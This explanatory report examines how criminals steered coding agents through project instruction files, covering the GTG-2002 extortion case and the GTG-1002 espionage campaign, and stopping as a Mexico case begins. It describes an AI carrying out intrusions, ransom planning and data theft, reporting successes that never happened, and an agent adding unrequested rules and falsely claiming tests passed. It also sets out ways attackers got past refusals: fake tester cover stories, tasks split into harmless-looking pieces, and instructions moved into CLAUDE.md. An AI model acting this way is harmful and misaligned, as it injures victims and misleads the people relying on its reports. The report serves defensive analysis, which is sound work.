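# Criminal use of coding agents steered by project instruction files

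## What is a project instruction file, and what is refusal training?

A coding agent is a language model run in a loop that reads files, writes code and executes commands until it finishes a task. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two of the best known. A project instruction file is a plain text file in a project's folder, usually named CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, that gives the agent guidance such as how to build the program and which tests to run. Programmers write these files to avoid retyping the same guidance in every session.

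Since 2025, criminals and state-backed hackers have used commercial coding agents to carry out intrusions. Some of them wrote their goals, their methods and a claim to be authorised testers into the project instruction file. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, yet the models carried out much of the work in the documented intrusions. One possible reason is that refusal training has concentrated on what users type into a chat, while the harmful part of these jobs reached the model by another route. Judging this explanation requires knowing how text reaches a model inside an agent and what refusal training consists of.

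### One task through the loop

The model only takes in text and produces text. The software around it, called the harness, does everything else, such as assembling the model's input, running its tools and asking the user for permissions. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) follows a small job through OpenAI's harness. A user asks for an architecture diagram, which shows how a program's parts fit together, in the project's README, the file that introduces the project to newcomers.

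Codex puts a lot of other text before that request. It starts with a system message, whose content OpenAI's server controls, the definitions of the tools the model may call, and general instructions that ship with Codex. It then adds a message that describes the sandbox (the limits on which files a command may change and whether it may reach the network) and gives directions on when to ask the user before running something. The user's standing instructions follow, then a short note of the current folder, and finally the typed request. Together, these make up the context, the text the model works from when it produces its next output.

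In Bolin's example, the model's first output is a tool call, a request to run a command that prints the README. The harness runs the command, adds the call and its result to the end of the earlier text, and sends everything back to the model. The model now has the README in its context and can make another call, perhaps to edit the file. The loop continues until the model produces a message for the user instead of a tool call, such as a report that the requested diagram is finished. If the user complains that something is missing, the harness appends the complaint and the loop starts again.

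Bolin notes that a single user request can set off hundreds of tool calls, each of which lengthens the context. The user's own words can therefore become a small fraction of the text the model works from. When the conversation grows too long for the model to process, Codex replaces it with a shorter version.

Codex also gives each message a role, which indicates how much weight the model should give that message. Bolin lists the roles, from highest to lowest priority, as system, developer, user and assistant. Assistant messages are the model's own.

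| Text | Who normally writes it | When it enters | Label in Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| System message | OpenAI | At the front of every request | system |
| Sandbox and permission rules | Codex, from the user's settings | Before the user's own material | developer |
| Project instruction file | The user or the project's team | Before the first chat turn | user |
| Chat turn | The user | When the user presses enter | user |
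| Tool result | Whoever wrote the file, program or web page | After each tool call | a separate type of item, for tool output |

### Where CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md sit

Codex therefore gives the instruction file and the chat turn the same label. Claude Code has a similar arrangement. According to Anthropic's manual page *How Claude remembers your project*, Claude Code loads CLAUDE.md at the start of every session and adds its contents as a user message after the system prompt. A user who wants text in the higher-level system prompt has to supply it separately when launching the program.

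Anthropic describes the file as "context, not enforced configuration". The model tries to follow it, but strict compliance isn't guaranteed, and if two files contradict each other, the model may pick one arbitrarily. OpenAI sounds a little firmer. According to its *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, Codex reads the files before doing any work and joins them from the project's top folder down to the current one, and later files override earlier ones because they come later in the prompt. But the earlier text stays in the prompt, so "override" describes how the model tends to treat conflicting text, not a rule the harness enforces. Anthropic seems to have grown more cautious about which files take priority. In June 2026, its manual gave a project's rules priority over a user's personal ones because they load later, but by November it stated that neither set overrides the other.

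Instructions in a project file can outlast those typed in conversation. When Claude Code condenses a long session, it reloads the main CLAUDE.md from disk into the context, whereas guidance that the user gave only in conversation can be lost. Anthropic advises keeping the file under 200 lines because the model follows longer files less reliably, but Claude Code will load a file of up to four mebibytes, which is millions of characters. Codex stops adding files when their combined size reaches 32 kibibytes, unless the user raises the limit.

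Guidance written for one agent can also be used with a rival agent, with little or no rewriting. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now supports AGENTS.md custom instructions* (2025) announced that GitHub's agent would read AGENTS.md alongside CLAUDE.md and GEMINI.md, the equivalent for Google's agent. Claude Code read only CLAUDE.md in June 2026, but now reads AGENTS.md if a project has no CLAUDE.md.

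The same words can reach the model by two routes. If the harness loads a file at launch, the model receives the text as the user's guidance. If the model opens that file with a tool during the job, it receives the text as a tool result. This matters because developers train models to rank instructions by where they come from. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls this the chain of command.

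### Skills, memory, permissions and sub-agents

Besides instruction files, coding agents can use skills, memory files and sub-agents. A skill is a stored set of instructions, sometimes with scripts, for one kind of task. It enters the context only when the user invokes it or the model selects it as relevant. Memory files hold notes that the model writes for its own use, such as a user's corrections or the state of a long project. Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its memory index at the start of every conversation. A sub-agent is a separate run of the model to which a coordinating agent gives one part of a job. It has its own context, which may not include everything in the coordinator's.

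Permission settings determine which commands the agent may run, which files it may touch and when it must stop and ask for approval. Anthropic's harness enforces them regardless of the model's output. The user sets them unless an employer has locked them. They protect users from their own agents, but they don't protect the owner of another computer that a user has decided to attack.

### Whose agent is it?

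Attackers abuse instruction files in two ways. A criminal can write the file for his own agent so that it helps him break into other people's systems. Or an attacker can plant a file in a project that an innocent developer will open, so that the developer's agent acts against the developer. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) separates the two and describes the second as the same inheritance mechanism used in reverse. This report is about the first, in which criminals steer their own agents.

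Planted files often do not need to persuade the model of anything. Check Point Research found that a malicious settings file in a shared project could make Claude Code run commands before the developer could read them. Anthropic has since patched the flaw. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) later described a real case involving a suspected North Korean group that Google calls MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE. According to the summary in Bureau of AI's *Suspected North Korean hackers rigged victims' Anthropic Claude Code*, the group entered the code repositories of cryptocurrency organisations and changed Claude Code's configuration files so that the victims' own tool downloaded a backdoor, a hidden way back into their machines.

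Vendors have built defences against malicious instructions from third parties, but these do not stop a user who writes the malicious instruction file himself. Claude Code shows an approval dialog when a project's instruction file pulls in text from outside the project folder. Anthropic says the dialog protects users from files that other people commit to a shared project. In ordinary sessions, Claude Code shows no such dialog for a user's personal instruction file, on the grounds that the user wrote it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published statement of how its models should behave, likewise lists malicious instructions hidden in a website among the ways a third party might mislead a model. A criminal who writes his own CLAUDE.md is the user, so the file expresses what he wants, and he also controls the permission settings. The remaining defences are the model's refusal and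 any monitoring the vendor does.

### Two measurements of what the files do

How strongly does such a file steer an agent? Two experiments from late 2026 give partial answers.

In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) tested one 278-word rules file on four agents: Claude Code, Codex, Google's Gemini CLI, and OpenCode running a DeepSeek model. The agents worked on small web applications that Dhuri had built, each with a three-step task. Claude Code worked on twenty applications, and the other agents worked on the first twelve of those. Dhuri used tests hidden from the agents to score their work with the rules file, with a neutral file of the same length, and with no file. All agents ran with permission prompts off, and Dhuri deposited the hypotheses and analysis code before the run.

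Three of the agents' scores moved by less than 2.5 points. Codex fell from passing 99.0 per cent of the hidden tests to 67.7 per cent. It passed all of them under the neutral file, so the content of the rules must have caused the drop, not the presence of a file. The cause was a conflict between two rules, which Dhuri had not planned. One rule told the agent to do exactly what the task asked. Another told it to add idempotency keys, labels that let a server recognise a repeated request and so avoid, for example, charging a customer twice. Codex followed the second rule, so one line in the file led it to impose a requirement that the task had not asked for. In 11 of its 36 steps, it reported that the job was finished and every test had passed, when its code had failed more than half of Dhuri's hidden tests. Those 11 steps come from only four applications, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

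Dhuri also tested whether a file can restrain an agent by presenting three of the agents with temptations, including an access token with wider powers than the job needed and a shortcut that would destroy data. The agents rarely attempted anything forbidden. With a filter blocking forbidden requests, there were 5 attempts in 90 steps, all by OpenCode, 3 without the rules file and 2 with it. An error in Dhuri's script left the filter on in both conditions for three of the four kinds of temptation, so it is still unknown whether the rules file changes what an agent does when nothing blocks it. Dhuri's interpretation is that the file "acted as advice".

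Dhuri's rules were well meant, but Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller (2026) wrote malicious ones for *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* ("memory files" is their name for CLAUDE.md and similar files). They took 36 tasks, three for each of twelve classes of security weakness, from SecRepoBench, a benchmark in which an agent fills in missing code in a real C or C++ program. For each class they wrote two files that presented leaving out safety checks as good engineering, one as mild guidance and the other as a forceful demand. Claude Code and two configurations of OpenCode did each task without a file, with the mild file and with the forceful one. A completion counted as secure if an input known to crash the faulty program no longer caused a crash.

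The files changed the share of secure completions by between minus 8 and plus 6 percentage points, and four of the six changes were improvements. Each task was run only once per condition, so the researchers could not tell a shift of fewer than six tasks from chance, and every shift was smaller than that. The task-by-task comparison also looks like noise. In 30 of 204 pairs, only one of the two completions was secure, and in 15 of those 30, the secure one was written without the file.

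Claude Code named the file in about two thirds of its final messages to the user. OpenCode's models mostly mentioned it only in their reasoning, the working text they produce before an answer. In its reasoning, the DeepSeek model called the forceful file an attack in a third of sessions and the mild one in none. Recognising the attack did not reliably help. In the 18 sessions where the reasoning called the file an attack, the code changed from secure to insecure in three and from insecure to secure in two, compared with the run that had no file.

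The small effects offer little reassurance. In that experiment, the user made an ordinary request for working code, and the file conflicted with it. A criminal's file and typed messages would support the same goal. Neither experiment tested that arrangement or asked an agent to attack anyone, so they show how an agent handles advice in a file but not how it handles a harmful goal in one.

### How refusal training works

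Developers first train a language model to continue text from a very large collection of web pages, books and code. After this stage, the model does not consistently refuse any kind of request. Refusal training comes later, mixed in with the training that makes the model helpful.

Refusal training usually begins with example conversations that pair a user's request with a good reply written by a person or another model. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make similar replies to similar requests more likely. When the request is harmful, the good reply is a refusal, often with a short reason and an offer of something safer.

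Examples alone cover too few cases, so developers also train the model on preferences. The model produces two replies to the same request, and a human rater, or a second model working from written principles, picks the better one. The developer uses many thousands of these choices to train a scoring model that gives higher scores to the kind of reply raters preferred. During reinforcement learning, the original model writes new replies, the scoring model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. If raters consistently prefer a polite refusal to working instructions for causing harm, the model comes to refuse more often, including on requests that appeared in none of the examples.

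A typical refusal training example is short. The user sends one message asking for a program that steals passwords saved in other people's browsers. The reply is a refusal and an offer to explain how to keep saved passwords safe. Developers also include similar but harmless requests, such as a student asking how browsers store passwords, and pair them with full, helpful answers, because a model trained only on refusals soon starts refusing harmless questions too.

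In such an example, the harmful request is in the chat turn, usually right before the reply, and a reader can see what is wrong with it from the request alone. The context contains no instruction file or tool results, and the model has to withhold an answer rather than a command, as an agent would. Most publicly available refusal datasets look like this. Anthropic and OpenAI do not release the training data for their commercial agents, so outsiders cannot tell how many of its examples put the harmful instruction in a file instead.

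## How did an extortionist use an instruction file against 17 organisations in 2025?

In late August 2025, Anthropic published an account of a criminal who had used Claude Code to break into organisations, copy their confidential data and threaten to release it unless they paid. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) labels the operation GTG-2002. GTG stands for Generative Threat Group, the company's internal term for people it has observed abusing AI, according to *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026). The attacker used a CLAUDE.md file to store preferred attack methods and a false story about authorised security testing.

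According to Anthropic's report, the operation "potentially" affected at least 17 organisations, including government bodies, health care providers, emergency services and religious institutions. Other accounts soon dropped the qualifier. The Japan Times (2025), for example, reported that the scheme had "impacted" at least 17 organisations. The qualifier matters because Anthropic can observe how people use Claude but not what happens inside a victim's network, and an agent's record of its own success can be wrong. In an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025, Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained login details that did not work, according to the company's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025).

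Little is public about the people involved. According to Gizmodo's *Chatbot’s Crime Spree Used AI to Grab Bank Details, Social Security Numbers*, Anthropic declined to identify all the victims but confirmed that they included a defence contractor, a financial institution and several health care providers. Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, said the campaign appeared to come from one hacker outside the United States. These press accounts rely on Anthropic's report and staff, so they do not independently corroborate the story.

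Anthropic called the method "vibe hacking", a term it credits to security researchers and a play on "vibe coding", which means describing a program in ordinary language and letting an AI write it. The name suggests an operator with no technical skill, which may be misleading here. OODA Loop quotes Klein telling The Verge that one sophisticated person can now do what used to take a team of them, which is a claim about capable criminals rather than beginners.

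### From network scan to ransom note

The attacker looked for weak entry points rather than a particular kind of victim. Claude Code scanned thousands of VPN endpoints, the gateways staff use to reach an organisation's internal network from outside, and sorted the results by country and technology. Once inside a network, it searched for the most important servers, collected login details and helped the attacker reach other machines. It also worked on malware, altering an existing tool for hiding network traffic so that Windows' built-in antivirus would not recognise it. When the first disguises failed, it suggested others.

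Few of the criminals Anthropic has caught use its models this deep inside a network. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that the company banned between March 2025 and March 2026. Only 54 had used a model for lateral movement, which means moving from one machine to another after breaking in.

Claude Code then extracted thousands of individual records, including social security numbers, bank details, patient information and documents covered by US controls on arms exports, and organised them so they could be used to make money. One target was a church. In a video about the report, Anthropic's threat intelligence staff described how Claude looked for the computers of the church's administrators and financial staff and found records of its donors. The attacker then asked for an extortion scheme, and Claude identified the donor list as leverage,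 since the church might pay to keep its members' names and donations private.

The attacker threatened to publish victims' stolen files instead of encrypting them and selling back the key, as ransomware gangs usually do. The pressure to pay therefore depended on what the files contained. Claude Code analysed the financial records to work out a suitable ransom for each victim. It also drew up what the report calls "profit plans". Anthropic's illustration of one covers the organisation's budget, cash, investments, salaries and donors. It then compares several ways to profit, with estimates of their revenue or chance of success: blackmailing the organisation, selling the data to other criminals, or blackmailing the people named in it.

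The ransom notes appeared when the victim's machines started up. They quoted the victim's exact financial figures and number of employees, and made threats that drew on the regulations of its industry. They set deadlines of 48 to 72 hours, with penalties that grew over time. The report puts the demands at $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin in one passage, but describes them as occasionally exceeding $500,000 in another. It is unclear whether anyone paid, according to Gizmodo, though its article opens by calling the scheme the most profitable of its kind.

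### What the file contained

Anthropic has not published the attacker's CLAUDE.md. The version in its report is a simulation that mostly describes, in brackets, what each part contained. The session summaries, profit plan and ransom note printed with it are also simulations. These simulations show what kinds of text were involved, but nobody can use them to study the attacker's wording or reproduce the case.

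The simulated file begins by claiming that the user is a security tester working for companies under support contracts. It instructs the agent to communicate in Russian, retain context, keep logs, aim for full access and use every technique available. Most of the rest describes intrusion methods stage by stage, with a seven-step checklist for each new network and a reminder to be stealthy. According to the report's main text, the real file also included a scheme for deciding which targets to attack first.

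The simulated file does not mention extortion. If the bracketed labels are taken at face value, it could pass for the working notes of an aggressive but legitimate tester. The criminal purpose appears instead in the simulated session summaries. In one, the user's requests include turning access into money through digital currencies or black markets. Another describes the main work as a "security assessment" of a government financial institution and, in the next line, gives extortion as the ultimate goal.

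This casts some doubt on the idea that the file gave the model the harmful part of the job. If the simulations are accurate, the file supplied the cover story and the methods, and the plainly criminal requests came later in the session. The church example fits that reading, because the attacker asked for the extortion scheme after Claude had collected the data. The attacker probably typed this request as a chat turn, though the captions do not specify this. The evidence is only suggestive, because Anthropic's paraphrase is so compressed that it could have left out an incriminating line.

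### What the attacker gained from a file that loads every time

The report describes the file as giving Claude Code "persistent context for every interaction". The harness keeps reloading the file, so the attacker did not have to explain the supposed contract again for each victim or risk it dropping out of the model's context halfway through an intrusion.

This was a practical advantage in an operation against many organisations. Anthropic says the structure let Claude Code standardise its attacks while adapting to different networks. Its staff described the agent finishing with one victim and moving on to the next. The rule about logs probably helped too, because a later session could read which passwords had been stolen and which machines compromised, details that an instruction file does not record.

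The file persisted between sessions, which explains how one person could repeat the operation with little effort. The attacker could have got much of the same benefit, with more work, by pasting the same text into the first message of every session. Claude need not have been more willing to follow the file than a chat message, and the file's persistence does not show that Claude would have refused the same instructions if they had arrived another way.

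The attacker had also turned off confirmations, according to one of the simulated summaries. If the real session was the same, Claude Code ran commands without asking first.

### A "preferential guide"

Anthropic plays down the file as "simply a preferential guide" and writes that the attacker still relied on Claude Code for tactical and strategic decisions, such as how to get into a network, which data to take and how to word the demands. In the video's similar account, the attacker provided a guide at the beginning, told Claude to use whatever else it knew and to keep trying until it succeeded, and then offered only "gentle steering".

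Anthropic has described the model's independence in different ways. Klein told The Verge, as quoted by OODA Loop, that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end". In November, when Anthropic wanted to show that the espionage campaign went further than this one, it wrote that humans had remained "very much in the loop" in the extortion campaign. Both statements can be true if the attacker chose the goals and made corrections while Claude ran the commands. But the logs are not public, so outsiders cannot count how many decisions the model made on its own.

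If the remark about the guide is right, Claude already knew enough to conduct the attacks, and the file mainly recorded which methods the attacker preferred. The file could still have been important in getting Claude to agree to help. Hired security testers scan networks and test passwords every week, so the early stages of an attack look like a normal engagement when a claim of authorisation is loaded before the first request.

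The claim explains the later stages much less well. A tester under contract has no reason to price a client's patient records for sale or write the client a ransom note. These requests contradicted the cover story, but Claude continued anyway. The story may still have influenced Claude, or the many completed steps already in the context may have made one more seem unremarkable. Claude might also have written the notes without any file. The published evidence isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

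One comment in the video suggests that placement mattered. A member of Anthropic's team says the attacker "found the right prompt and put it in the right place" to get past both the model's training and the defences behind it. The speaker does not name the place, but CLAUDE.md is the obvious candidate. Asked how the trick worked, the team describes role play in which the attacker posed as an authorised tester, which a person can do just as easily in chat.

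Testing the placement theory would require giving the same model the same requests through the file and in chat, then comparing the results. Anthropic's report contains no such comparison and does not name the version of Claude involved. It also includes no record of refusals in this case. Claude may never have refused, or Anthropic may have left the refusals out. Anthropic does discuss refusals in the case of a different criminal, who used Claude to write ransomware for sale. According to the captions on Hugging Face, Claude refused that person many times before producing the code.

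### Conflicting dates

Accounts differ on when the attacks took place. Anthropic's August report dates the attacks on the 17 organisations to "just the last month", which would mean roughly late July to late August if counted back from publication. The Hacker News dates the activity to July 2025. Anthropic's November report describes the findings as "identified in June 2025". Gizmodo reports that the operation lasted more than three months.

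A long operation with one especially busy month would reconcile some of these, but not all. Anthropic (2025) says in a shorter post accompanying the August report that it banned the accounts as soon as it discovered the operation. If it discovered the operation in June, those accounts could not have attacked anyone in July. The company may have written "last month" in an internal summary weeks before publication and never updated it, but it has not explained the difference.

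The dates would help in judging Anthropic's defences, because a ban after one month reflects better on them than a ban after three. Anthropic also does not say what first alerted it, so readers cannot tell whether an automated system or an investigator found the operation.

### Anthropic's response

Anthropic banned the accounts and worked on a misuse classifier, a separate model that flags likely abuse, for this type of operation. The August report describes the company as starting to develop the classifier, whereas the accompanying post describes it as already developed. Anthropic also introduced a new detection method so that its routine enforcement would pick up similar behaviour, but gave no details.

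The company also shared technical indicators of the attack. The report identifies the recipients only as "key partners", and the post identifies them only as "relevant authorities". In the video, staff said the indicators they share include internet and email addresses, which other companies can use to find the same people on their own services and remove them.

All of these measures detect or exclude abusers, and Anthropic does not say that any of them changes how Claude learns to refuse. Anthropic says it has also incorporated the case into its "broader set of controls", but does not specify whether those controls include training.

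## How did the 2025 espionage campaign divide an intrusion into harmless-looking tasks?

In mid-September 2025, a few weeks after publishing the extortion case, Anthropic detected a larger operation, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it labels GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations in several countries, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. In its full report that November, Anthropic wrote that it had validated "a handful of successful intrusions". A Wall Street Journal article reproduced in the AI Incident Database puts the number at up to four.

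GTG-1002 built a program around Claude Code that ran an intrusion as a series of small technical jobs, whereas the extortionist had given Claude a file with a cover story and a list of methods. Anthropic does not mention a CLAUDE.md file in the GTG-1002 case. It refers to "carefully crafted prompts and established personas" but does not explain whether people typed these, stored them in files or had their program generate them. Another possible explanation for Claude's compliance in this case is that it never had enough of the plan in its context to refuse.

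### Who did what

In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein of Anthropic says that a human operator entered a target and clicked a button. The attackers' program, which Anthropic calls a framework, then had Claude examine several targets at once. Claude worked mostly with free tools that security testers also use, such as network scanners and password crackers. It connected to these tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking models to outside software.

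The framework tracked how far each attack had got, moved it from one stage to the next and combined the results of separate sessions. Claude also kept notes in text files on the systems it had found, the login details it had collected and the progress of the attack. Operators could use these notes to resume an interrupted attack or pass the work to a colleague. Anthropic saw signs that the group later handed its access to other teams.

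Humans made perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack.

| Stage | Claude's part | The operators' part |
|---|---|---|
| Start | None to speak of | Chose the target |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped the target's systems and looked for weaknesses | Reviewed the findings |
| Break-in | Prepared and tested a way in, then used it | Approved the move to a real attack |
| Spread inside the network | Collected login details and tested where they worked | Authorised their use and access to the most sensitive systems |
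| Theft | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | Approved what to take |

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, based on the pace, volume and pattern of the requests. At the peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second. (Anthropic's shorter summary originally had "thousands of requests per second", which the company corrected the next day.) Claude also took in far more data than it produced, which suggests to Anthropic that it was analysing stolen material rather than explaining things to a person.

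This evidence makes it hard to believe that someone was typing each request, but it doesn't establish what percentage of the work was human, and Anthropic doesn't show how it calculated its figure of 10 to 20 per cent for the whole operation. In one of the report's two worked examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes. The human share of the time in these examples was between about 1 and 14 per cent, a lower range than Anthropic's overall figure. That figure must measure something other than time, or include work that the examples leave out.

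The percentage also seems to exclude the work of building the framework, which Klein told CyberScoop was the hardest part and had to be done by humans. He estimated that the campaign would otherwise have needed a team of about ten people, so the reduction in labor was large even if the percentage is rough.

### Which part of the system had the whole plan?

The operators knew the purpose, since they picked the targets and approved the thefts. According to Anthropic, the sub-agents worked "without access to the broader malicious context". This is plausible for some jobs. For example, a sub-agent given only an address and told to list the services running there cannot determine whether the owner agreed to the scan.

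Anthropic's account is less clear about what divided the attack into these jobs. One passage says the framework used Claude as the "orchestration system" that split attacks into tasks for sub-agents. The next paragraph describes Claude as an "execution engine" within a larger system, whose "orchestration logic" tracked the state of the attack. If ordinary code divided the attack, every run of Claude could have been given only a fragment. But if a coordinating run of Claude divided it, that run must have had the target and the aim of breaking in within its context, so the smallness of the tasks cannot explain why it complied. Both descriptions could be partly right, with human-written code moving the attack between stages and Claude planning the work within each one. Anthropic published a simplified diagram of the system but no prompts or code, so outsiders cannot determine how the work was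 divided.

Some of the tasks were harmful even on their own. In Anthropic's example of a database theft, Claude logged in with stolen credentials, extracted password records, created a hidden account for later use and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. A human reviewed the results only at the end. In June 2026, Anthropic added that Claude had decided what to probe next and what data to collect as the attack went on. Claude needed the results of earlier steps in its context to make those choices. Anthropic's statement that each task "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation" probably describes the scanning much better than the data theft.

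### The division of tasks or the cover story?

The operators also falsely claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and convinced Claude that it was helping with defensive tests. According to Anthropic's shorter summary, they told Claude that it was an employee of such a firm. In both versions, they claimed authorisation much as the extortionist did.

Anthropic has not been consistent about which of the two methods mattered more. In the full report, it writes that "the key was role-play". In the summary, it starts with the division into "small, seemingly innocent tasks" and mentions the security firm only afterwards. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models, testified under oath about the campaign in December 2025, and the transcript, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), contains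 both orders. In his written statement, the attackers first deceived Claude "in some instances" and then, once it was complying, spread the work over many accounts. In answer to a question, he described the small components first and the deception last.

In the written version, if Claude had already agreed to help, the attackers did not need to split the work to persuade it. But spreading the pieces over many accounts would still make the pattern harder for Anthropic's monitoring to detect. There is also a practical reason to divide the work. Anyone who wants to examine thirty organisations at once will split the job into parts that can run at the same time, whether or not the model would accept the whole job.

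The cover story probably did more than the division into small tasks to get Claude through the openly aggressive steps. A supposed testing contract can excuse a break-in, but a break-in is still a break-in when it is the only task. The division may have helped by keeping the story plausible. If a single run of Claude had had all the targets in its context, it would have been harder to believe that government agencies, banks and chemical companies had all hired the same tester. Neither method explains well why Claude sorted stolen data by intelligence value, which fits a testing contract no better than the extortionist's ransom notes did.

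This judgement is based on the kinds of task involved. Anthropic has not published a test in which Claude received the same small tasks without the story, or the whole job with it. Graham's phrase "in some instances" means Claude may have done some of the work without being told the story. As in the extortion case, Anthropic gives no count of refusals.

### False successes and detection

Claude was not a reliable hacker. It reported login details that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries. According to Graham's statement to the House Committee on Homeland Security, it also reported successes that had not happened. The operators had to check its results, which reduced the time they saved. Klein told CyberScoop that Claude did not move from listing a target's systems to testing them until a human had reviewed the list. The approval points therefore let the operators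 catch errors as well as stay in charge.

The deception gave the attackers time, but Anthropic writes that "the sustained nature of the attack" eventually "triggered detection". Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that this happened within two weeks of the first confirmed offensive activity. An automated system at Anthropic raised an alert, and staff then investigated. He mentioned misuse classifiers and YARA rules, patterns that analysts write to recognise malicious material, but did not specify which kind of system had raised the alert. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them.

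Representative Seth Magaziner asked why detection took two weeks. Graham said that the attackers used a network that hid where the traffic came from, that the separate components looked harmless, and that the attackers claimed to be doing ethical testing. Magaziner replied that a request to find one's own vulnerabilities should raise an instant flag. But companies make the same request when they want to fix their systems. Flagging every such request would catch many defenders, and would not by itself distinguish them from an attacker who lies about the purpose.

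### The dispute over the evidence

Security researchers sharply criticised the report, mainly because it contained no technical indicators, such as internet addresses or file fingerprints, that other organisations could look for in their own networks. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, wrote that "there's nothing in the report" for defenders to act on, and that existing products could already detect the techniques it described. A security specialist who writes as djnn, quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, complained more broadly that readers could verify very little, because Anthropic had not identified the tools or the stolen information, or explained how a response team might recognise an AI agent in its network.

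Other companies have published more than Anthropic. The Stack points to the security firm Volexity, which included indicators of compromise when it described another suspected China-linked group's use of language models a month earlier. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) reports that Anthropic did not answer the outlet's request for technical information.

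Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology firms, research laboratories and others that had information-sharing agreements with it, but did not want to give them to the general public. Everyone else therefore has to rely on Anthropic's account. Graham later repeated under oath that Anthropic had shared the indicators with partners, including rival AI developers.

Some critics attacked Anthropic's motives, including Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who accused the company of using dubious studies to frighten people into regulating open models out of existence. Anthropic does have commercial and political interests in how the public sees such attacks, which is a reason to want more evidence, but LeCun cited no error in the report when he made this accusation.

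Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, doubted that the attack was as autonomous as Anthropic claimed. In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), he asked why models would give attackers what they want 90 per cent of the time while other users get flattery, obstruction and hallucinations. But Anthropic's figure is the share of the work that Claude did, not the share of requests it accepted or carried out correctly. A model could fail often and still do most of the work if the framework kept having it try again.

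Ars Technica also asks how useful the automation was if only a few of about 30 attempts succeeded, and whether people working in the usual way would have done better. Nobody has published a comparison that would answer this. There is less disagreement about novelty than the tone of the argument suggests. Beaumont said the attackers invented nothing new, and Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the campaign had produced no fundamentally new techniques. Anthropic saw the change as one of speed and scale.

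The evidence for attributing the campaign to China is only partly public. Graham cited the technical features of the disguised network, targets that matched known Chinese interests, and operators who kept Chinese office hours, lunch breaks and national holidays. Klein told CyberScoop there was further evidence he could not disclose. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would choose a closely monitored American model, and suggested they wanted to be noticed. Graham's simpler explanation was that Claude was among the best models available and that US export controls had held back China's own. Anthropic lobbies for those controls, so this explanation also suits its policy argument.

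Jen Easterly, a former director of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but asked for different evidence than most critics did. She wanted prompts, code samples and failures, and an account of how often humans had to intervene. This material would explain Claude's behaviour better than indicators such as internet addresses, which can help confirm an intrusion and connect it to a group but cannot show what the attackers told the model, which tasks it received together or whether it ever objected.

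The campaign now has an entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques maintained by the American non-profit organisation MITRE. The entry describes the group as having a "likely China nexus", which is more cautious than Anthropic's "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. Every technique in the entry cites the same source, and the descriptions follow Anthropic's report closely, so the entry provides little independent confirmation. In one place it goes further than Anthropic did, listing the attackers' testing servers as infrastructure taken over from someone else, whereas Anthropic mentions only "dedicated penetration testing systems".

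Guru and colleagues report that, as of June 2026, the catalogue also had no identifiers for a model that runs successive stages of an attack on its own, which Anthropic considered distinctive about the case. They say Anthropic was discussing possible additions with MITRE. They gave GTG-1002 the maximum score of 100 on Anthropic's risk scale, even though the group used only 30 catalogued techniques, about as many as dozens of accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk. They attribute the high score to the way the group's framework let Claude chain those techniques together.

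## What happened in Mexico when the model refused in chat?

Anthropic reported no refusals in the extortion and espionage cases and did not release the logs. More is known about a third case because outside researchers recovered the attacker's conversations with Claude. Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, the attacker used Claude Code and an OpenAI model to break into Mexican government agencies. In one conversation, Claude objected to the attacker's instructions. The attacker then stopped arguing and supplied a long hacking reference for the project's CLAUDE.md file. About 40 minutes after the refusal, the attacker was running code on a government server with Claude's help.

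Gambit Security, an Israeli startup, found the conversations in publicly available traces of recent attacks, according to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026). Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* dates Gambit's first account to 24 February 2026 and its technical report to 10 April. Gambit had a commercial interest in a dramatic case. It released its first findings alongside news of $61 million in funding, and Gambit Security's *Prevention has lost its edge. Resilience is the winning play* (2026) uses the breach to argue that companies should prioritize recovery over prevention.

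But other companies have examined evidence from the same campaign, which gives this case more outside support than either of the earlier ones. Oasis Security's *Uncovering Claude-Assisted Attacks on Mexico* (2026) describes Spanish-language logs, stolen files and passwords from a server the attacker controlled. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, lists the same server address in its account of later activity it links to Gambit's report. Dragos, which specialises in industrial systems, analysed 350 artefacts from the intrusion at a water utility in the Monterrey area. Most were malicious scripts written by AI, and Dragos concluded that Claude had been the main technical operator, according to Small Wars Journal's *Dragos Documents First LLM-Assisted Strike on Water Infrastructure in Mexico* (2026).

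### The recovered record

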